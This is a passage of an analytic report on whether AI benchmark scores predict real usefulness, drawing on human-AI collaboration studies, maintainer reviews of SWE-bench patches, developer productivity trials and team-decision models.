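Averages can hide large differences between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it on individual questions. Chang and colleagues compared the two question by question and found a correlation of about 0.45, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Some of the shortfall is noise, because each question had only a handful of human answers. But when the researchers simulated data in which people with the model were exactly as accurate as the model alone, and drew equally small samples, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains little of it.

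A person deciding whether to use the chatbot cares more about how much it will improve her chances of answering correctly. The model's solo accuracy predicted that improvement less well, with a correlation of about 0.27. When Chang and colleagues combined the model's solo accuracy on a question with people's unaided accuracy on it, their predictions had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63 with joint accuracy. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so even 0.63 leaves about 60% unexplained.

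The transcripts help explain why. For a benchmark to accurately represent these conversations, the person must give the model the question roughly as written, the model must answer it, and the person must submit that answer. This happened in only 34% of the conversations.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) address the separate question of how well a particular person will do. They analyzed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI, using either Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4o. Raw percentages are a poor way to compare these people because some of them drew harder questions than others. The usual remedy is item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the test's difficulty (Stanford AIMS Lab, *AI Measurement Science*).

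In its simplest form, the method gives each person i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty dⱼ, both on the same scale. The chance that the person answers correctly alone depends on the difference between the two:

P(correct, alone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − dⱼ))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Nobody observes θ or d directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Someone who got half of a hard set right can therefore get a higher ability estimate than someone who got two-thirds of an easy set right. Riedl and Weidmann use a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity.

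To handle answers that people gave with AI help, the model needs two more quantities. One is the contribution of AI system m, written here as αₘ. The other is the person's collaborative ability, κᵢ, which describes how well she does with an AI system compared with other users. A stripped-down equation with these parts is:

P(correct, with system m) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κᵢ + αₘ − dⱼ))

(The full model also allows for moment-to-moment changes in how a person deals with the assistant.) Two people might each have a 50% chance of solving a question alone but differ in collaborative ability, with one at 0.5 and the other at −0.5. With the same assistant (α = 1), their chances become 82% and 62%. Testing each person alone, or testing the assistant, would not have revealed this difference.

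If people who are good alone were equally good with AI, the model would not need κ, because θ would predict their performance with AI just as well. The researchers tested this by fitting the model with and without κ and comparing how much probability each version gave to answers it had not been fitted to. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), a later paper that draws on the same analysis, reports that the version with separate abilities predicted better by 50.9 units of log probability, about five times the standard error of 10.2. The two abilities are still related, since the people who were best alone also did best with AI overall.

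Riedl and Weidmann report an average gain of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. They call this gain synergy, but this report calls it uplift. Uplift was only 6 points higher with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, which agrees with ChatBench's finding that little of a model's lead when working alone carries over to its users. This agreement may be weak confirmation, because the models are the same, the subjects that Riedl and Rosas mention also occur in ChatBench, and both analyses may use the same conversations.

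People who performed worse without AI gained the most from it. Part of that could come from the shape of the curve that converts the underlying scale to percentages. Adding one unit on that scale takes a person from 50% to 73%, but it takes someone who starts at 90% only to 96%. An assistant that helped everyone equally on the underlying scale would therefore still appear to help weaker people more when gains are measured in percentage points.

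Riedl and Weidmann suggest that theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and doesn't know, helps people work well with AI. People with stronger theory of mind performed better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Small moment-to-moment changes in how well a user took the AI's perspective also correlated with changes in the quality of its replies. This fits with the vague questions in ChatBench, since a person who thinks about what the chatbot can't see is more likely to tell it.

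Riedl and Rosas also report that AI brings no benefit to people whose theory of mind is at zero on their scale. They estimate the benefit at −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. The top of that interval is close to the 0.80 benefit they estimate for ordinary users on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so the result does not establish that there is no benefit.

Riedl and Rosas also use those unsolvable questions to argue that people were not just copying the AI's answers, since a system that can't solve a question has no correct answer to copy. The ChatBench transcripts suggest otherwise, because models regularly reached the right answer in conversation to questions they had failed alone. In one ChatBench pilot, 63 of the 66 changes from a wrong answer to a right one matched what the chatbot had told the person. Riedl and Rosas can reply that an answer which appears only when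 the two interact should be credited to the pair, and by their definition it should. But a person who got the answer by asking a better question and copying the reply has contributed something different from one who worked it out with the AI's help.

Another limit is that each person had only one AI partner. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that κ therefore can't separate a general skill from a good match between one person and one system. A firm that wanted to select staff by collaborative ability would need to know whether someone with a high κ works well with AI in general or just with GPT-4o.

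Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differ from data from the human tests for which the method was designed. This concern applies less to the 667 people here, who are much like ordinary test-takers, than to the two AI systems. Two values of α are too few to show how a system's contribution to its users depends on its solo score.

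### After training for the score

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b differ in size, training data and many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training one system for a higher score. A 2017 experiment comes closer because it compared a system before and after such training.

Abhishek Das and colleagues built a pair of programs for a guessing game. The answerer sees a photograph. The questioner starts with only a one-sentence caption, asks about the photograph for several rounds, and then tries to pick it out of a large collection. Both programs first learned to imitate dialogues between people. They then played together and were trained toward better guesses with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. This extra training moved the questioner's ranking of the right photograph from about 1,000th out of roughly 10,000 to about 500th.

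Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, replaced the questioner with people. In their game, GuessWhich, a person recruited online asks the answerer nine questions, then clicks on photographs from a much smaller pool until she finds the right one, with a bonus for finding it quickly. The researchers collected 560 games, half with the answerer trained only to imitate people and half with the one given the extra training.

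People needed slightly more guesses with the answerer that had the extra training (7.19 on average) than with the one trained only by imitation (6.86), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Players also rated the two about equally for accuracy, fluency, understanding and three other qualities. The researchers concluded that progress measured between machines does not seem to predict progress with people.

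Their own figures suggest a less dramatic reading. They also had the programs play each other on the same pools of photographs:

| Questioner | Guesses with the imitation-trained answerer | Guesses with the reinforcement-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation-trained program | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-trained program | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Changing the answerer also made almost no difference when a program asked the questions. The trained questioner needed 0.6 to 0.9 fewer guesses than the untrained one. On these photographs, the machine teams therefore improved mostly because of the questioner, the role that people took over in the human teams, so people had little improvement in the answerer to benefit from. Chattopadhyay and colleagues notice that the answerer hardly matters in the machine teams and suggest testing the questioner with a human answerer as a next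 step, which would have been the better test of their conclusion.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit from the extra training. The margin of error on each human average was about half a guess, so the data are compatible with a true benefit of 0.4 guesses. That is more than the largest benefit the answerer brought to a machine questioner, which was 0.3 guesses.

There is very little evidence from studies with people on whether a benchmark keeps its meaning once developers optimize for it. GuessWhich did not find that training for the score made the system a worse partner, but it does show how a team's score can hide which member improved. This problem arises whenever developers train two programs together and then pair one of them with a person.

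### Few models, and old ones

If benchmark scores had nothing to do with usefulness, ranking AI systems by each would still sometimes give the same order by chance. With two systems, the rankings would agree half the time. Three systems have six possible orders, so the rankings would match exactly once in 6, and with four systems they would match once in 24. Researchers often call a result significant if chance would produce it less than once in 20, so a study of four systems can meet that threshold only if the rankings match exactly. A study of five could meet it even if two neighboring systems were swapped, because the exact match and the four orders with one such swap make up 5 of the 120 possible orders, which is also one in 24.

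ChatBench uses thousands of conversations to measure joint performance with GPT-4o and with Llama fairly precisely, but it compares only two systems. Any other difference between them, such as reply length or tone, might explain the result as well as the benchmark score does, and adding participants wouldn't change that. In the programming experiment, one model responded more slowly than the others, and users judged it less favorably for that, regardless of its benchmark score.

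Mozannar and colleagues deliberately chose models with clear gaps between their benchmark results, and Chang and colleagues compared a strong model with a weak one. Such gaps make an effect easier to detect, but they also make the rankings more likely to agree than they would be for the closely matched systems at the top of a leaderboard. Merali's translation experiment, which used 13 models, is much the best of these studies in this respect, but its task was easy.

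The findings about single questions suffer less from this weakness because they rest on hundreds of questions, but they cover only two models. Newer models have overtaken every model in these experiments. The GuessWhich programs are even older, from a generation that could barely hold a conversation, and people using them beat random guessing by only about 25%.

How much a result's age matters depends on what caused it. The size of the gap between GPT-4o and Llama is specific to those two models and can't be assumed to hold for a pair released this year. Effects caused by users may last longer. GPT-4o alone got 97% of the physics questions right, and people using it scored 13 points lower. A perfect successor could improve on the solo score by only 3 points, so knowing more physics would not have closed most of that 13-point gap. A model that asked for a missing figure might have, and some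 newer models may do this well enough to make the ChatBench numbers obsolete.

The programming result is probably the most outdated. Its chat assistants had no access to the code in the editor, whereas current coding agents read the files and run the tests themselves. If missing context kept GPT-3.5 from saving people more time, a similar experiment today could show that benchmark gains translate into time savings better than they did in 2024. It could also show that the time people need to read and check the agent's work is a new bottleneck.

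## Software development: passing tests and saving developers time

Software projects record almost every step of their work, so programming is the field where researchers can best compare benchmark scores with what happens afterwards. One small bug made a function that splits text into sentences return three for "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", one for each exclamation mark. The example comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which followed programmers through 246 tasks of this sort. To fix it, a developer edits the code and submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect. A maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, either asks for revisions or merges the change into the main version. Users get the fix in the project's next release.

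A coding benchmark usually covers only the code change and grades it with automated tests. A maintainer may still reject a fix that passes. Even if the maintainer accepts it, the developer may have spent longer on it with AI than without. And a project that merges twice as many fixes doesn't necessarily ship twice as much software.

The study of merge decisions below compares different models on the same problems, so it can directly test whether benchmark scores predict usefulness. The randomized trials compare AI with no AI, and the data from companies and code-hosting sites mostly compare developers before and after they adopted AI, so they mainly measure the uplift from using it.

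### What a maintainer would merge

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and then writes a patch. Two sets of tests check the patch. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the second already passed and should still pass. For the sentence splitter, the first set would check that the birthday greeting comes back as one sentence, and the second that ordinary paragraphs still divide correctly.

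METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, asked four active maintainers from three of these projects to review models' patches as they would ordinary pull requests (METR, 2026). The 296 patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They didn't know which patches came from a machine.

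The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human repairs, so a good deal depends on the reviewer's taste. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points lower than test scores (35 points without it), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some maintainers may have recognized the human repairs, which would make the adjusted gap look too large. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of the 27 problems that METR checked, so in this small sample they were more often too lenient than too strict.

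Some rejections were for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke something else or didn't solve the problem at all.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Opus 4's gain came mostly from patches that passed the tests but were badly written. Sonnet 4.5 passed only 3 more than Opus 4, but its code quality improved, and so did the share maintainers would merge. GPT-5 passed 61, about the same as Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. With about 60 patches per model, none of these differences is precise, but they suggest that when models have similar test scores, the score is a poor guide to whose code a maintainer would prefer.

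METR also estimated that merge rates were improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. That result is fragile, because the difference shrinks to 4 points (standard error 12) when the sample includes only models that led the field at release, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

Like the expert grades in UpBench, a merge rate obtained this way still measures a model working alone. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR also thinks that better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The study shows that test scores overstate how often a model produces finished work, but it doesn't measure how much unfinished work helps a developer, which could be a lot if tidying a patch takes ten minutes and writing it takes two hours.

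The problem also occurs in larger tasks. The human solutions in this sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, while those in METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), which covered 18 tasks from two large projects, averaged more than 500 lines. Agents (models that can run commands and edit files by themselves) often got the main function right there too, but left out tests, broke formatting rules or wrote poor-quality code. That study covered a single model, and METR's own staff judged its work.

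### Time with and without AI

The trial by Becker and colleagues at METR measured what developers gain when they can use AI as they please. It ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks before the draw matters because AI can change what people count as a task, for example by leading them to split one piece of work into three.

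When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared the times, including any revisions after review:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for predictions, and they expected reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. AI actually increased completion time by 19% (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). After the study, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their completion time by 20%.

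The slowdown in the trial was surprising because, according to METR, the leading models of early 2025 could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without human help. METR now thinks its results on merging make the slowdown slightly less surprising. The trial is evidence against treating a model's solo score as a measure of how much work it saves, but it doesn't show whether a weaker model would have slowed the developers down even more.

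Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn against applying the result to less experienced developers, other kinds of project or later models. An earlier trial suggests how much the setting matters. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task, and those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. The researchers chose the task, and the engineers used tools built for Google's own code. The METR developers were repairing projects they already knew very well, so an assistant had less useful information to add.

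The programmer Simon Willison offered another explanation, that AI tools take much longer to learn than people assume. Only 44% of the METR developers had used Cursor before. If he is right, the developers were slowed partly by learning the tool, which they would not have to do again.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group time.

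METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The true saving across all ten is 18.5%, but if the developer withholds those three, the trial measures 5%.

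The data had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. Some didn't finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concludes that developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025 and that its estimate is likely a lower bound, but it calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

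Estimates of what the trial missed vary widely. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data under assumptions chosen to favor AI and estimated a speedup of about 20%. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code and estimate how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. A language model's guess at the unaided time is not strong evidence, since developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

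The 19% slowdown remains good evidence that an AI system can score impressively when working alone and still slow developers down, though it is not a reliable measure of current tools.

### Twice as many pull requests

Company data avoid the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure from early 2025.

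Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is a 46% increase at the level of use the company had reached by the end of the study. Simpler estimates, which average over early and late months, range from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest are not statistically significant. He and colleagues see their results as close to the best case because the company paid for unlimited use. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

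The developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than the total. Quality, as far as the records show it, held up. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, did not become a larger share of the total. (Both measures can miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and code that will be hard to maintain.)

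The company's 85% merge rate seems to conflict with the finding that maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass their tests. Part of the explanation is that the company's developers could correct an agent's work before submitting it and again after review, while the models on SWE-bench could not revise theirs. The stable merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality because people reviewed a smaller share of the code. Pull requests tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

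In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains through to published software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and measured six kinds of output. The next unit up from a file is a commit, a set of edits that a developer saves together with a short description. The table gives the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

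| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 25 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

The headline results, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are rounded from the last column. They add up effects from different groups of developers (autocomplete users from 2022 and agent users from 2025), so the researchers didn't observe either increase in a single group. The dash is there because autonomous agents can't publish a release.

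The commit and release figures also come from different samples. A percentage change cannot be calculated from a starting value of zero, so the release estimate excludes developers who had no releases in the weeks before adoption. Of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit estimate, only 2,800 are in the release estimate. AI raised commits most among the least active developers, so the change in sample could explain part of the decline down the table. Demirer and colleagues found the same decline among developers at different levels of activity, which suggests that the change in sample does not explain all of it.

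Their explanation is that each stage combines what the previous stage delivers with human work, and that more of one is worth little without more of the other. They fitted this model to the autocomplete figures. With their values, if a stage receives u times as much as before and human effort stays the same, its output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × u⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

This cannot exceed 1.59, however large u gets. Applying the formula once for each of the five stages between lines of code and releases shows that a tool that produced unlimited code, but helped with nothing else, would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete raised them by 10%. Interactive agents raised them by more, apparently because they also help at later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, and it assumes that every stage works alike, but it shows how a large, real gain in writing code can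 lead to only a small gain in releases.

A count of releases could also understate the gain. A project that publishes every month may put twice as many improvements into each version without publishing more often.

Data from app stores make that less convincing as a full explanation. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together collected no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

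### Better models or thinner review

Someone who trusts benchmarks can argue that the scores correctly predicted a gain, because the benchmarks measured the ability to write code and developers did produce more code. On this view, if reviewers are overloaded, projects keep their old release schedules and nobody downloads the result, then organizations have wasted that gain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review comments per thousand lines had fallen across 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They fell for changes written both with and without AI, so reviewers seem to be paying less attention in general, not just reacting to machine-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their author. *These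 Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, but notes that maintainers may read a change without recording a review.

But the models do cause some of the losses. METR's maintainers were paid to review carefully, didn't know who had written the code, and still found that some of the models' patches failed to solve the problem. Even if a benchmark measures code accurately, it doesn't help a manager much in predicting finished software. That also depends on how much reviewing her staff can do, which a model's solo score doesn't measure.

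The claim that later models reversed the slowdown is plausible, and two of the production studies provide relevant evidence. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These users' gain in commits declined and then leveled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. It rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5, a large advance judging by both benchmark results and reviews. The researchers interpret this as evidence that better models, rather than practice, drove the gain. They saw no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change.

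He and colleagues found that output grew with each developer's accumulated use of AI, and they could not separate this growth from the effects of new models. When they tested their method by pretending that a model had come out in August 2025, the fictitious release seemed to raise output as much as the real ones. Opus 4.1 did come out that month, which makes this test less reliable. Their main difficulty is still that everyone at the company was using AI more when the new models arrived, and the early adopters on GitHub may have been too.

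Comparisons between rival products have a different flaw, which is that each product may have different users and tasks. Commits rose by 199% among users of Claude Code and by 94% among users of OpenAI's Codex, but Demirer and colleagues point out that different people choose each tool. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests from Codex faster than those from other agents, perhaps because developers give Codex simpler tasks.

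A trial that assigned models at random would avoid all of these problems. Mozannar and colleagues randomly assigned most of the models in their study, but they used short exercises and assistants that only suggested code or answered questions in a chat window. Nobody has yet run such a trial with current agents and real projects. It should be easier to run than METR's trials, because developers who refuse to work without AI would have it for every task and only the choice of model would be random.

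## When a person and an AI do better together than either alone

Most of the software trials measure uplift but not synergy, because they don't test the agent without the developer. Synergy is easier to study in decisions with a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture or whether a borrower will repay. In the simplest arrangement, a person can only accept an AI system's advice or set it aside and solve the case herself.

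### Accepting advice or solving the case

Suppose half of a clinic's cases are easy and half are hard, and a doctor gets 92% right in each half. System A gets 90% right in each half. System B gets every easy case right but only 70% of the hard ones, so it scores 85% on its own and would rank below A on a leaderboard.

If the doctor can tell easy cases from hard ones, she should accept B's advice on the easy half and solve the hard half herself. Together they get 100% of the easy cases and 92% of the hard ones right, or 96% overall. A is slightly less accurate than she is on both halves, so she does best by ignoring it and stays at 92%. B is the better partner despite its lower score because it makes all its mistakes on cases she can recognize as hard.

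In practice she will sometimes misjudge which half a case belongs to. Let e be the share of easy cases on which she accepts the system's answer, and h the share of hard ones. The team's score in percent is then:

with A: 92 − e − h

with B: 92 + 4e − 11h

B is the better partner if she accepts its advice on easy cases more than twice as often as on hard ones. To beat her own 92%, she has to accept it at least 2.75 times as often. If she accepts 90% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones, she gets 93.4% with B and 90.9% with A. If she can't tell the halves apart and accepts half of all answers at random, she gets 88.5% with B and 91% with A, so the solo scores rank the two correctly. (She would do better still to ignore both.)

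These figures treat the doctor's time as free. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include its cost. In their model, a correct final decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving a case costs λ in time and effort whether or not the answer is right. Write q for the system's confidence in its recommendation and p for the person's accuracy. Her expected utility, meaning the average payoff she can expect, is:

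if she accepts: q − (1 − q)β

if she solves: p − (1 − p)β − λ

She should therefore accept whenever q is at least p − λ/(1 + β). The minimum confidence required of the system is lower for cases that take more effort. The table applies this rule to the clinic, with β = 1 and a doctor who always makes the better choice.

| Cost of solving a case (λ) | Doctor alone | With A | With B, if she can tell the halves apart | With B, if she can't |
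|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B's advantage disappears once λ reaches 0.24. Above that, A is the better partner even for a doctor who sorts the cases perfectly, because A lets her stop solving cases altogether. Solo scores are therefore a better guide when the person's time is valuable relative to the harm from a mistake than when she would work through the hard cases herself anyway.

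### Training for the team's result

Developers usually train a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) to give a high probability to the right answer on every case. Bansal and colleagues instead trained one to maximize the expected utility of the person and the classifier as a team. The classifier's accuracy on cases the person will solve herself doesn't affect this measure, so training can lower accuracy on those cases to raise it on cases where she will accept the classifier's advice.

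This method is hard to use on a new classifier, which starts out unsure about nearly everything. When the classifier is too unsure for the person to accept its answer, small changes to it don't affect the team's utility, so training gets no signal about how to improve it. The researchers therefore started with a classifier already fully trained to be as accurate as possible, then adjusted it.

They tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones (two on loan repayment, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital). The main tests assumed a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so she accepts the AI's advice when its confidence is 75% or more. The table gives the results for simple linear classifiers on the real data, before and after retraining for the team.

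| Data | Accuracy | Expected team utility | Team utility from actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 73% → 48% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75% → 74% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 67% → 50% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88% → 88% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

The abstract reports improvements in expected team utility, shown in the middle column. But the accuracy of the accepted recommendations, shown in the last column, fell on all four datasets. It also fell on all four when the researchers used small neural networks.

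The two measures differ because expected utility depends on the system's confidence. A correct recommendation counts as 0.6 at 80% confidence and 0.98 at 99%, but the person would accept both and get a payoff of 1 each time. A system can therefore raise expected utility by becoming more confident in answers she already accepts, without changing her payoff. Bansal and colleagues defend expected utility as the standard measure for decisions under uncertainty, but they acknowledge the mismatch and show that their training procedure isn't the only cause. When they searched exhaustively for classifiers with better actual outcomes, using simplified versions of the data, the gains on new cases from the real datasets were at most 0.007.

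On the FICO data, the retrained system had low confidence in every prediction. The person therefore solves every case herself, which gives her a utility of exactly 0.5. The original classifier was worse than having no AI when measured by expected utility, but better when measured by actual outcomes.

The clearest success was on artificial data that the researchers built to illustrate their argument, where accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the utility from actual outcomes rose from 0.593 to 0.654. Gains in expected utility were larger when the simulated person was less accurate, and on most datasets they shrank as the penalty for mistakes increased.

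No people took part in this work, and Bansal and colleagues call studies with people an important next step. The model also assumes that the user is rational, equally accurate on every case and right to trust the system's stated confidence. Their paper proves that the most accurate system need not be the best partner, but it gives little reason to think that developers who train for accuracy are losing much on these four tasks.

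### Updates that break learned habits

The doctor has to learn where B fails from its past mistakes, as the bookkeeper did with the handwritten invoices. Suppose the developer replaces B with a version that gets 90% right in both halves, raising its solo score from 85% to 90%. If she keeps accepting its answers on the easy cases and solving the hard ones herself, the team's score falls from 96% to 91%. She can regain one of those five points by noticing the change and ignoring the new version. She can't regain the other four, because the system no longer beats her on any group of cases. An update that kept the easy half at 100% and raised the hard half to 80% would also score 90% alone, but it would leave the team at 96%.

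*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, reports a test of this problem with people. Each participant made decisions with an AI adviser over 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced the 80% accurate adviser with one that was 85% accurate. Teams improved if the new adviser's errors were compatible with what participants had learned about the old one. If the new adviser made errors where participants had learned to trust the old one, teams did worse despite the higher accuracy. Performance later stabilized, so some of the harm may be temporary.

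This is more direct evidence than the training experiments, because real people did worse with a system that had a higher solo score. It also covers a common situation, since developers update their systems all the time. The same paper found that retraining on more data made classifiers more accurate, but their compatibility with the previous version could be surprisingly low. Its proposed remedy is an extra training penalty for mistakes that the old version didn't make, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

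*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tests a method meant to reduce that drawback by fitting the update to each user. In one set of tests, one version of the method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another. A single compatibility score for an update may therefore hide large differences in how it affects individual users.

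### Evidence that both already have

When a person and an AI system reach the same answer from the same evidence, the second opinion is worth little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the stand-alone value of the AI's information from its marginal value, which is how much it could improve the decisions of someone who already has her own information. The paper interprets rising scores on fixed benchmarks as evidence that the stand-alone value is increasing. The marginal value can be almost zero even when the stand-alone value is high, for example if an expert and an AI system both read the same X-ray.

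The gain from combining a person's judgment with an AI's can also be much larger. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. The two together could therefore be very useful for deciding whom to treat, even if each is nearly useless for this alone.

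People don't always combine their own judgment with an AI's well. Amin and colleagues show that the gain from AI equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. They focus on correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. A doctor who has read a blood test and then hears from an AI system that used the same test may count the test twice and become too sure.

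To see when this does more harm than good, they model a person and an AI system estimating an unknown number from many small clues. Precision, written τ, measures how much information someone has. Write τ₀ for what was known beforehand, τH for the person's information and τA for the AI's, and let ω be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)

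AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τA)

person with AI: 1/T + 2ωτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The term with ω is the loss from overlap, and it is zero if the person and the AI share no clues. The table gives the resulting thresholds when τ₀ and τH both equal 1, so AI precision is expressed as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap (ω) | AI precision above which it helps the person | AI precision above which it does better alone than with her |
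|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 45% | 0 | 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |

At 67% overlap, a weak system makes the person's decisions worse. A better system improves them, but once its information is 10% more precise than hers, the system does better alone. At overlaps above 75%, the more precise of the two should always decide alone.

Making an AI more capable doesn't reduce the overlap between its evidence and the person's if it keeps drawing on the same pool, because the proportion of new to redundant clues stays steady. A new kind of sensor could reduce the overlap. In this model, a person who corrected for the overlap would get more help each time the AI improved, so a better system harms the team or fails to help it only because the person misuses it.

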